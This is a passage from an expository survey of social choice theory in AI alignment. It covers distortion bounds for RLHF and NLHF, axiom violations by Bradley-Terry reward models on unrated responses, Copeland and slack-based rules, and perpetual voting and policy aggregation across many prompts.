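| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | 54.3% |

At each step, two of the three groups prefer the new response to the previous one, even though average utility keeps falling towards zero. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the sequence, the fitted scores rise at every step, and training selects the last response. McKelvey's chain of majority votes led to a bad outcome in the same way. Reward training avoids such an outcome when raters compare responses across the whole sequence.

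Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, also fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. It deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent either. The theorem shows that there is no general bound on the error, not that the leaderboard's ranking is wrong.

### What the guarantee leaves out

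All these results concern one prompt at a time. They assume the policy can take any permitted distribution over responses to that prompt without affecting its responses to other prompts, and they ignore errors in generalising from similar prompts. The bounds also assume unlimited labels. With one comparison per person, the error term in NLHF's guarantee shrinks only when the number of labels is much larger than 1/p², where p is the sampling probability of the rarest response. For 1,000 equally likely responses, that means far more than a million labels on a single prompt.

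The number 2.34 also depends on how we measure utility. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no policy could have a distortion above 2, because nobody's utility exceeds 1. The cap of 1 limits how much more one person can have at stake than another, as the equal-length voter types did in the previous section. All users share the same β, so the model cannot represent a careless rater with strong preferences.

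A model can have high average utility and still serve a minority badly. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

### Distortion in linear social choice

Assuming that utilities depend on features is another way to remove the number of alternatives from the bound. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) describe each voter and each response by d non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Utility is again a weighted sum of the response's features, with the voter's numbers as the weights. They also assume that the responses are varied enough that, for each voter, some mixture of them has features equal to that voter's weights.

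For each of the d features, their deterministic rule picks the response with the most of that feature, then holds a plurality vote among these candidates, of which there are at most d. Every voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d, and one of the candidates has at least 1/d of that feature, so the voter's favourite candidate is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner gets at least 1/d of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/d³. Since no response can have an average utility above 1, the distortion is at most d³. No deterministic rule can do better than order d².

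The best randomised rule has a distortion of order √d. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so √d is 64. This is a large loss, but unlike √m, it does not grow when the model generates more responses or copies of old ones.

The distortion still grows with d, so no constant factor holds for every number of features. This seems to conflict with the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues, and with the finding in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person identifies the best average response. The three papers differ in what they assume:

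| | Gölz and colleagues | Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik | *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Unlimited random draws from a population | A fixed electorate | Unlimited random draws from a population |
| Answers | Noisy, with a known link to intensity | Complete and exact rankings | One exact answer each |
| Comparisons | Among a fixed list of responses | Among a fixed list of responses | In any direction the developer chooses |
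| Utilities | Any values between 0 and 1 | Linear in non-negative features | Linear, with types of equal length |
| Average utility | Within a factor of about β/2 of the best | Within a factor of order √d of the best | As close to the best as desired |

Even a complete ranking of a fixed list, which is more than most raters provide, only narrows a voter's type to a region. In the worst case, every type lies at the least favourable point of its region. Noise in the answers would help show where in the region a voter lies. Choosing the comparisons freely removes the problem for the average type, because the questions no longer depend on which responses are on the list.

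### Measurements on real data

Ge and colleagues also compute the worst-case distortion for 100 users' rankings of 25 films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and for rankings of the five example statements on abortion policy from the survey described earlier. The distortion fell as they used more features, contrary to what the general bounds suggest. The difference may arise because the general bounds come from artificial profiles. These figures are still worst cases over utilities that fit the rankings, not observed losses.

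Measuring an actual loss requires ratings as well as comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and tested the resulting policies on held-out ratings. In the main experiment, each simulated choice went to the coffee the person had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee.

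The largest distortion among six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population, averaged 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for serving the coffees uniformly at random. NLHF raised average utility in the population but lowered it in several groups, which its guarantee doesn't cover. A version that serves different mixtures to different groups reduced the distortion figure to 1.08. With β = 4, NLHF's figure was 1.27.

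In a second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. NLHF's figure was 1.36. The uniform mixture did worse this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

These losses are far smaller than the worst cases above, partly because of the set-up. Brodkey and colleagues limited every policy, including the benchmark, to a KL divergence of 0.5 from the uniform mixture, so none could serve any one coffee more than about 73 per cent of the time. They also had to assume that the same rating means the same utility to everyone. Their main comparison does not include RLHF, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of RLHF's distortion.

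## Do voting axioms hold for responses that nobody rated?

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so it can score responses that no rater has seen. When training adjusts a parameter to fit one comparison, the scores of other responses change too. An axiom can therefore hold for the responses in the training data and fail for a new one.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, helpfulness and harmlessness. Two raters care only about helpfulness and a third cares only about harmlessness. They compare three responses:

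| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | −1.5 | 0.47 |
| R | 4 | −5 | 0.94 |

Two raters rank three responses R, Q, P from best to worst, and a third rater ranks them P, Q, R. Bradley-Terry training gives each of the two features a weight of about −0.94. The resulting scores agree with the majority on every pair, and the raters are not unanimous on any pair, so Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency both hold for these three responses. The language model then generates a response S with a value of 0.5 on both features. All three raters would prefer S to P, but S gets a reward of −0.94 and comes last.

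The set of rated responses caused this. The responses that the majority prefers are somewhat more helpful than the alternatives but less harmless by a larger margin, so training can reproduce the votes by penalising both features. If the raters had also compared S with the other three responses, both weights would have been positive (about 0.72 and 0.35), and S would have ranked above P.

### Axioms for every possible response

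Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has concentrated on generalising to new outputs and neglected how to aggregate preferences when raters disagree. They restate three axioms so that they apply to scores instead of winners, and to all responses and all voters in a population, including those missing from the training data. Each voter's utility is again a weighted sum of a response's features. For a chosen margin ε, which may be zero, the axioms are:

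- **Unanimity.** If every voter values response a above response b by more than ε, the reward of a must exceed that of b by more than ε.
- **Condorcet consistency.** If the voters on average value a above b by more than ε, the reward of a must exceed that of b by more than ε.
- **Consistency.** If the rule puts a ahead of b by more than ε for every sufficiently large subset of voters, it must do so for the whole population.

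The second axiom has the same name as the classical one but uses average utility instead of a majority count. Suppose two voters value a above b by 0.1 and a third values b above a by 0.5. A majority prefers a, but b's average utility is higher by 0.1, so the restated axiom requires b to score higher. Read literally, the third axiom counts the whole population as one of the subsets, so no rule can violate it. The classical version refers to the separate groups of a partition.

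With linear rewards and a margin of zero, a reward satisfies unanimity for all possible responses exactly when its weights are a combination of the voters' weights with no negative coefficients. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, provided there is some change to a response that every voter would welcome. In the example, the voters' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no such combination has a negative weight on either feature.

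Scoring responses with the voters' average weights therefore satisfies unanimity and the restated Condorcet consistency. But a developer can learn the average weights from pairwise labels only under strong assumptions, such as the equal-length voter types discussed earlier.

### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues introduced **linear social choice** in their 2024 paper on axioms. As in the linear models of earlier sections, each voter ranks the responses by a weighted sum of their features. The voting rule takes these rankings and must return one that a single vector of weights can produce, whereas in classical theory it may return any ranking.

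If three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature, which rules out four of the six possible rankings. Ge and colleagues therefore limit pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the majority ranking, to cases where some linear reward can produce that ranking.

Bradley-Terry training provably violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency in this setting. The result holds for every convex loss function that never decreases as the rejected response's score rises relative to the preferred one's, as long as some scores give a smaller loss than a tie does. A loss is convex if each additional point in the rejected response's favor adds at least as much loss as the previous point. The result therefore also covers hinge loss and exponential loss, two common alternatives.

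Adding one rated response, T, to the opening example shows the failure. T has 0.01 on both features, so it is slightly better than P on both. All three raters compare all four responses and prefer T to P. The fitted weights are about −0.94 and −0.93, almost the same as before, so T scores about −0.02 and P scores 0. The fitted reward therefore reverses a unanimous preference in the training data. It also violates majority consistency, because the majority ranking is R, Q, T, P, and a reward that counts only helpfulness would produce that ranking.

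Here every voter has ranked every response, so the failure does not come from uneven sampling of pairs, unlike the failure in the earlier counterexample from Noothigattu and colleagues. A reward function that could set each score independently would have put T above P, because the Borda count respects unanimity.

A linear reward has this freedom when there are few enough responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that with d features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the feature vectors line up in a special way. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so the limit is 4,097 responses. Under these conditions, the reward can also match the scores an unrestricted fit would choose, so it preserves any unanimous preference among the rated responses if raters compare all pairs equally often. But P, Q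 and R also met these conditions, with two features and three responses, and the reward still ranked the unseen response S last.

### A Copeland rule for linear rewards

Training on majority labels, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues proposed, satisfies both axioms when the reward function is unrestricted. Ge and colleagues prove that with a linear reward it restores pairwise majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality, as can every rule that uses only the majority verdict on each pair. If no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, such a rule has to reverse at least one majority verdict, and it can't distinguish a 51–49 vote from a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues construct a set of majority verdicts for which any ranking the rule returns would reverse a unanimous preference of some electorate that produces those verdicts.

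Their own rule, **leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality**, uses information about unanimous pairs as well. It works as follows:

1. Find all the pairs on which the voters are unanimous, and consider only linear rankings that respect them.
2. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

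For the four rated responses above, this rule returns the ranking R, Q, T, P. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if a majority of voters rank it first, and a winning response still wins if a voter moves it up.

Testing whether a response can take a given place requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For 2,000 responses, the rule may need to solve about two million linear programs. The rule also depends on every voter's ranking being linear in the features. If real voters' rankings aren't, there may be no linear ranking that respects all the unanimous pairs, and the rule then returns nothing.

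The rule needs only the majority's preference in each pair and the pairs on which everyone agrees, not complete ballots. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, but unanimity is hard to establish from a sample. If 90 per cent of people prefer one response to another, ten randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 35 per cent of the time.

The rule also violates separability, which requires, roughly, that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, their combined votes produce it too. The Kemeny rule restricted to linear rankings satisfies separability but violates Pareto optimality. Requiring it to follow the voters on every pair they unanimously agree on restores Pareto optimality, but the rule then violates separability.

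These guarantees also apply only to the listed responses. Many weight vectors produce the same ranking of a list but rank new responses differently. In the opening example, the weights (−0.94, −0.94) and (1, 0) both rank R above Q above P, but only the second ranks S above P.

### How training can overrule its only voter

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, explains these failures with an example that has only one voter. The voter's weights are (ε, 1), and there are three responses: a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−δ, δ). The reward's weight vector must have length 1. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit reverses the voter's preference between b and c when δ is small enough. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numbers are:

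| Response | Features | Voter's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The fitted weights are about (0.998, 0.055). They put b above c, although the only voter prefers c and there is no noise in the data. The loss on each comparison shows why:

| Comparison | Length of the feature difference | Loss with fitted weights | Loss with the voter's own weights, scaled to length 1 |
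|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.289 | 0.512 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.741 | 0.671 |
| Total | | 1.344 | 1.677 |

Responses b and c have similar features, so no permitted weights can separate their scores by much, and ranking this pair correctly reduces its loss only slightly. The other two comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, so putting almost all the weight on that feature reduces their loss by much more. Any weights that score c at least as high as b have a total loss of at least 1.495.

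Without the limit on length, training could keep the weights pointing in the voter's own direction and make them longer and longer, which would bring all three losses towards zero. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget that the comparisons compete for.

With several voters, disagreement can limit the length of the weights even when no explicit limit is set. If some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss includes a term for each side, so a large lead in either direction increases the loss. Disputed comparisons therefore keep the weights short, as the comparisons with Q and R did in the earlier example, and leave little of that length for a unanimous but short comparison such as T against P.

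### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward function does not necessarily solve the problem. They keep the voters linear but allow the reward to be a polynomial in the features. For any polynomial degree fixed in advance, training can still violate both axioms, even with only two features and three voters, all of whom give non-negative weights to both features.

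The opening example is a simple case of their construction. Two voters care about the first feature and one about the second, so they disagree about every pair except one. The proof places the responses so that scoring each one by minus the sum of its two features fits the disputed votes as well as any scores could. It uses enough responses that no other polynomial of the permitted degree gives the same scores. For degree k this takes k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. One of the last two responses is slightly better than the other on both features, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

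A similar proof shows that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, if their parameters are bounded. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models. In each proof, they choose the data after fixing the model's size. The theorems therefore show that no fixed model size guarantees that the axioms hold, but not how often a large reward model violates them on ordinary data.

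### Evenly spread comparisons

The other option is to change the data. In linear social choice, what matters about a comparison is the difference between the two feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer which response, and its length determines how much the comparison affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore define Pareto optimality over all possible directions, including those that no comparison in the data covers. They prove that a linear reward satisfies this stronger condition if three things hold:

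- The comparisons cover all directions evenly.
- All the feature differences have the same length.
- At least two voters have weights that point in different directions.

The theorem applies to Bradley-Terry training and to other losses that are convex, never decreasing and bounded below.

The proof relies on symmetry. When the comparisons cover all directions evenly, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to the voter's own, and at any length a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the reward reverses a preference that all voters share, rotating its weights towards the direction they all prefer can reduce its angle to every voter's vector at once. This reduces every voter's contribution to the loss, so the original weights were not optimal.

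Hollender and Kraiczy note that the result still holds if the lengths vary within a fixed bound, provided that they vary in the same way for every direction and every voter. A counterexample with two features and two weighted voters shows that evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths depend on the direction. In the one-voter example, rescaling all three differences to length 1 puts c above b again, but only by a tiny margin, because the directions are still uneven.

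A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder. It may require new comparisons as well as reweighting the old ones, and the theorem does not establish how many comparisons would be enough. With thousands of features, some directions may not correspond to any pair of responses that a language model would write.

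Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly spread comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. Suppose 51 per cent of the votes come from one weight vector and 49 per cent from another. Majority consistency over all directions requires the reward to follow the first vector exactly, and a shift of two percentage points would require the reward to follow the second instead. A developer may prefer a compromise between them.

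### Written principles as voters

Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Even if each of 100 raters independently has an 80 per cent chance of preferring A to B, the chance that they all do is about two in ten billion. Pareto optimality therefore seems irrelevant to ordinary RLHF, but Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more for methods such as constitutional AI, where labels come from written principles. They treat each principle as a voter that prefers whichever response satisfies it better. If three principles each independently have an 80 per cent chance of favouring A, all three will favour it about half the time.

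Treating each principle as a voter restores much of the classical setting. The voters are few, the developer knows which one produced each judgment, and an AI rater can apply every principle to every pair, so the ballots are complete. A violation of Pareto optimality is also easy to recognise as a mistake, because it means a response can be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get a lower reward.

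Linearity may also be more plausible here. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a language model's internal features. Hollender and Kraiczy use this hypothesis to justify giving each principle a single vector of weights, though they call this a simplification.

With separate labels for each principle, a developer could also use a simpler method than training on everything at once. They could learn a weight vector for each principle and add the vectors with positive coefficients. By the equivalence described earlier, the sum would agree with the principles whenever they are unanimous, for all possible responses, if each vector was accurate. The one-voter example shows that even a single principle's vector can be wrong if training limits its length.

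In either case, the guarantee applies to the principles, not to the people the model serves. If the principles omit something users care about, most users may dislike a response that satisfies every principle better than another does.

### Measuring violations on real preferences

The theorems show that violations are possible, but not how common they are. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence. They add an adjustment, called **slack**, to the reward of each response:

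reward of response c = (weighted sum of c's features) + slack of c.

With enough slack, a reward can produce any ranking. The method finds the smallest total slack that lets the reward satisfy every unanimous and majority preference by a fixed margin, with each feature weight between −1 and 1. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, it first drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones. Unlike the leximax Copeland rule, it always returns an answer, and it solves only one linear program.

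The slack is specific to particular responses, so a developer scoring a new response can use only the feature weights. The weights that need the least slack may not be the best ones to use alone. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter, four responses and a single feature. The solution with the least total slack (3.03) has a feature weight that reverses the voter's preference on four of the six pairs, while a solution with a total slack of 4.95 reverses only two. They therefore propose a second version that also penalises each comparison the feature weights get wrong.

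They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for group deliberation. The dataset contains 2,710 small elections, in each of which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 elections, with 2,000 statements and 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the feature weights alone reversed a preference:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
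|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Standard training thus reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. The failure is uncommon, but it does occur outside artificial examples. The larger figure for majority preferences is less surprising, since Bradley-Terry training follows average win rates and isn't designed to satisfy every majority.

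The total slack was also small. With a margin of 0.00001, the first method needed about 0.002 over the 500 elections, while a reward that did not depend on the features would need at most 0.02.

However, these percentages were measured on the same comparisons that the methods were fitted to. The new methods are designed to satisfy those comparisons directly, so part of their advantage is to be expected. With 768 adjustable weights, they may also have fitted details of these 2,000 statements that don't carry over to others. A test on statements left out of the fitting would show whether the new methods also violate the axioms less often on statements that nobody rated, which is where a reward model is needed.

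### Do more features help?

With more features, a linear reward can match more of the raters' preferences. Dong and colleagues found that adding features reduces the loss from merging different responses but can increase the loss from inconsistencies that no single score can reproduce.

In the three-response cycle, each response would need a score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the next one's to reproduce its two-thirds win rate. But the leads around a cycle must add up to zero, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. The best fit also gives them equal scores if the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, so the predictions and total loss are the same in both cases. Adding a feature that distinguishes those two responses only moves the loss from one category to the other.

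More generally, a reward model can ignore additional features, so adding them can't increase the total loss if training finds the best possible scores. Dong and colleagues often measured an increase in total loss once the number of features passed an intermediate value. That increase must have another cause, such as limited data or incomplete optimisation. Their theory shows that additional features can reveal conflicts between raters, but not that a developer should use fewer features to hide them.

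A lower loss on the sampled comparisons does not ensure that the axioms hold for responses that nobody rated. Each additional feature adds a weight that training must estimate from the data. If the rated responses hardly vary in that feature, training can give it a weight that conflicts with what every rater wants.

### From a sample to the population

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies how often a decision based on a sample will agree with the population, rather than requiring an axiom to hold for every pair. It treats both people and issues as random samples. In preference training, an issue is a prompt with two responses, and each data point is one random person's judgment on one random issue. A policy determines an answer on every issue, including those outside the sample, and the developer can choose only from a limited set of policies, such as those that a given language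 model can represent.

The number of judgments needed depends on the VC dimension of this set, which here means the largest number of issues on which the permitted policies can produce every combination of answers. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's rate of agreement in the sample is within ε of its rate in the population if the number of judgments is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

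where V is the VC dimension and c is an unspecified constant.

The guarantee has to cover all the policies at once because the developer chooses a policy after seeing the data, and a very flexible set will contain some policy that matches the sample by luck. Qiu's majority vote mechanism picks the permitted policy that agrees with the most judgments in the sample. That policy's agreement with the population is within 2ε of the best any permitted policy can achieve, because the chosen policy's agreement may be up to ε lower in the population than in the sample, and the best policy's may be up to ε higher.

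For linear rewards, the VC dimension equals the number of features. With 4,096 features, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 5.6 million judgments, times the constant. HH-RLHF has about 169,000. The formula is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. It also assumes that raters are drawn independently from the population and that issues are sampled in proportion to their importance. The hired raters and model-generated pairs described earlier may not meet these conditions.

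Even when they do, the mechanism follows the majority only on average. If a certain kind of comparison makes up 0.5 per cent of all issues, a policy can reverse a unanimous preference on all of them and lose only half a percentage point of agreement. A larger sample doesn't necessarily correct this. When the issues are all the pairs from a fixed list and the policies are linear rewards, the mechanism approaches the linear version of the Kemeny rule as the sample grows. That rule can violate Pareto optimality even when it has every voter's complete ranking.

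## What changes when there are many prompts and repeated rounds of training?

The colour example involves one question, but a model has to respond to every prompt its users write. We can treat each prompt as a separate election among its possible responses, or we can hold a single election among policies, each of which determines the model's behaviour on all prompts. With ten prompts and two possible responses to each, we have either ten elections between two responses or one election among 1,024 policies.

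Standard training treats each prompt separately. It maximises the policy's average reward over prompts, and this average does not depend on how the answers to different prompts fit together.

### Majorities on separate prompts

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a model should add a warning to its medical, legal and financial answers, and three raters disagree:

| | Medical | Legal | Financial |
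|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Taking the majority on each question produces a model that always adds a warning, which no rater asked for. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour 1998) studies cases where the winning combination gets the fewest votes or ties for the fewest. It reports a real case from the 1990 California ballot, using the votes of 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County on 28 propositions. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so most combinations got no votes. The winning combination must also have got none, since no combination got fewer votes.

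With thousands of prompts, any rater is unlikely to want exactly the answers the model gives. This is harmless if raters only care how many answers they agree with. In the example, each rater gets their way on two of the three questions, for a total of six agreements, compared with five under Rater 1's policy. Brams and colleagues prove that, with three two-way choices, taking the majority on each question separately always produces the combination with the most agreements. They also show that this method amounts to a kind of Borda count over combinations.

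But suppose all three raters think constant warnings are worse than none, because users learn to ignore them. They would then all rank yes-yes-yes last, and voting on each question separately would violate Pareto optimality.

The two kinds of election can also conflict when each rater simply prefers the policy that agrees with them on more questions. Suppose two raters want all three warnings, and three others want only the medical, only the legal and only the financial warning respectively. Each warning then has three supporters out of five. Yet the three raters who want a single warning agree with a no-warnings policy on two questions and with an all-warnings policy on only one, so a majority prefers no warnings to all three. But a majority also supports each addition if we start from no warnings and add them one at a time. Majority voting on whole policies therefore produces a Condorcet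 cycle, although each separate question has a clear winner.

### When can raters judge each prompt alone?

A rater's preferences are **separable** if their ranking of the responses to one prompt stays the same however the model answers other prompts. This seems plausible for unrelated prompts. Someone who wants shorter recipes probably wants them regardless of how the model explains tax law. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume separability by measuring a person's welfare as an average over the queries that users send.

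Separability is less plausible when people care about equal treatment. A rater may accept a model that jokes about politicians from both parties, or from neither, but object to one that jokes about only one party. The rater can't express this by labeling a single joke, and has to guess how the model treats the other party. Similarly, someone may find each of a model's refusals reasonable but think it refuses too often overall.

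Factual answers also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a model answers three questions about a legal dispute:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Conitzer and colleagues mention this kind of result as a reason to worry that diverse feedback could make a system behave inconsistently.

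Developers could ask raters to compare bundles of answers, such as the two political jokes together. The number of combinations doubles with each additional two-way question, so this only works for small groups of related prompts. Developers could also exclude inconsistent combinations. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) examines how far groups of voters can still get a proportional say when such constraints link the issues.

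Another option is to settle the questions in order and tell raters the earlier results before they judge the next question. This works if preferences on each question depend only on earlier answers. It suits the turns of a conversation, but unrelated prompts have no natural order.

### Taking turns

If 60 per cent of raters prefer one kind of answer on ten similar prompts, majority rule selects that kind all ten times. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) gives a similar example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a majority would choose a French restaurant every time. Lackner considers it fairer to eat French food 60 per cent of the time and Indian food 40 per cent.

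**Perpetual voting** rules achieve this by using the history of past decisions. In each round, voters mark the options they approve of, and the rule gives more weight to voters who have often lost. In a rule called Perpetual PAV, a voter who has approved of s past winners has a weight of 1/(s + 1). With six raters who always want answer A and four who always want B, the first five rounds are:

| Round | Weight of each A supporter | Weight of each B supporter | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
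|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | A, on a tie-break |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | B |

The next five rounds give the same sequence of winners, so A wins six times and B wins four. Lackner calls this simple proportionality. If each of n voters approves one option and sticks with it for n rounds, every option should win as many rounds as it has supporters. Lackner and Maly (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Perpetual Voting*, prove that no rule can satisfy this if its weights depend only on how often each voter has lost.

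Perpetual PAV also counts rounds in which everyone agreed, a drawback that could matter a great deal for language models. After 999 uncontroversial prompts, all ten raters have a weight of 1/1,000, and A then wins the next 500 disputed prompts in a row. Perpetual Quota, another of Lackner's rules, avoids this. In each round, a rater's quota grows by the share of raters who approve the most popular option among those the rater approves. The rater's weight is this quota minus the number of past rounds they won, or zero if that is negative. An uncontroversial round adds 1 to both numbers, so it doesn't change the weights. Perpetual Quota also splits the ten prompts six to four.

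Picking a random rater to decide each prompt would give the majority six of the ten prompts on average. But the split would be exactly six to four only 25 per cent of the time, and the minority would get two or fewer prompts 17 per cent of the time. In Lackner's simulations, with 20 voters and 20 decisions, a similar random method gave less proportional results than most of the perpetual rules.

No rule can give every individual a fair share in all cases. Suppose ten prompts each have two possible answers, and 1,024 raters each hold a different combination of views on them. Whatever the model answers, one rater will disagree with all ten answers. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) studies how low a rule can keep such dissatisfaction when it doesn't know voters' future preferences.

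### Deciding all the prompts together

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) assumes that all issues are known in advance. Each person assigns a utility to every option on every issue, and their total utility is the sum over issues, so preferences are again separable. This lets people trade. For example, if one group cares most about answers on religion and another about answers on politics, each can have its way on the topic it cares about more.

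One way to find such compromises is to maximise the **Nash welfare**, the product of everyone's utilities. Suppose each rater in the 60–40 example gets a utility of 1 for every prompt decided as they prefer. If k of the ten prompts are decided as the majority prefers, the product is k⁶(10 − k)⁴, which is largest at k = 6. The sum of utilities is largest at k = 10.

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah prove that maximising Nash welfare satisfies Pareto optimality and **proportionality up to one issue**. The second property means that each person could get at least their proportional share by changing the decision on one issue. With n people, a person's proportional share is 1/n of the utility they would get if they decided every issue alone.

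This guarantee is weak when there are many raters. In the example, each of the ten raters has a share of just one prompt, so even majority rule satisfies the property. The property protects individuals and doesn't account for how many people share a view. The Nash solution gives the minority a much better outcome here than the theorem guarantees.

### What a model would need

To use either approach, a developer would need each rater's preferences on every prompt in the sequence. This requires labels linked to individual raters, and personal reward models to fill in the missing judgments. Maximising Nash welfare also requires knowing how much each rater cares about one prompt compared with another. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt don't provide that information.

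Perpetual voting also needs a record of who has won, but a deployed model usually answers each user without a record of its answers to others. The developer could instead apply the rule to a fixed list of prompts and train the model on the winning responses. If nothing distinguishes the six prompts that went to the majority from the other four, the model can't learn to tell them apart, and it would learn to give the majority's answer about 60 per cent of the time.

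Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard training on pooled labels can already have a similar effect. In their model, if users send the same mix of queries as in training, the average effect on each person is the same as if a randomly chosen labeler decided each query. This assumes the model chooses between two responses with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. The small values of τ discussed earlier would make it favour the higher-scoring response more strongly.

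Alternating between answers is also not always desirable. If 40 per cent of raters believe something false, they have no claim to four false answers out of ten. Lackner accepts that including everyone may be the wrong goal in high-stakes political decisions, especially when some voters hold extremist views. A user who asks one question sees only one answer, so a fair split over ten prompts benefits that user only if they care about the answers other people get.

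### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules directly to policies. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each possible action in each possible situation. Every policy is then a point in a geometric shape, and a person's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. There are infinitely many policies, so instead of counting those a person ranks below a given policy, the paper measures the share of the shape's volume they occupy.

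This makes it possible to define a Borda count, which adds up these shares over all the people. The researchers also adapt two fairness criteria:

- A policy is in the **proportional veto core** if no group can block it. A group with 60 per cent of the people can block a policy if more than 40 per cent of all policies are better for every member.
- A policy is **q-quantile fair** if everyone likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. The max-quantile rule looks for the highest possible q.

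We can apply these definitions to the ten prompts, with policies that may answer each prompt at random:

| Rule | Expected prompts for the majority | Expected prompts for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 10 | 0 |
| Proportional veto core | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Max-quantile | 5 | 5 |

The veto core gives the majority only 5.2 prompts because most possible policies split the prompts nearly evenly, so 5.2 is already better for the majority than what 60 per cent of policies would give it. With a single prompt, the same criterion would give the majority's answer a probability of 60 per cent. The max-quantile rule ignores group size and would still choose an even split if the raters were divided 99 to 1.

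Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The average of all possible policies achieves this, although it does not depend on anyone's preferences. To find better policies, they estimate the volumes by sampling and search for the highest q with a series of linear programs. Some voting rules are much harder to compute. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, even approximately.

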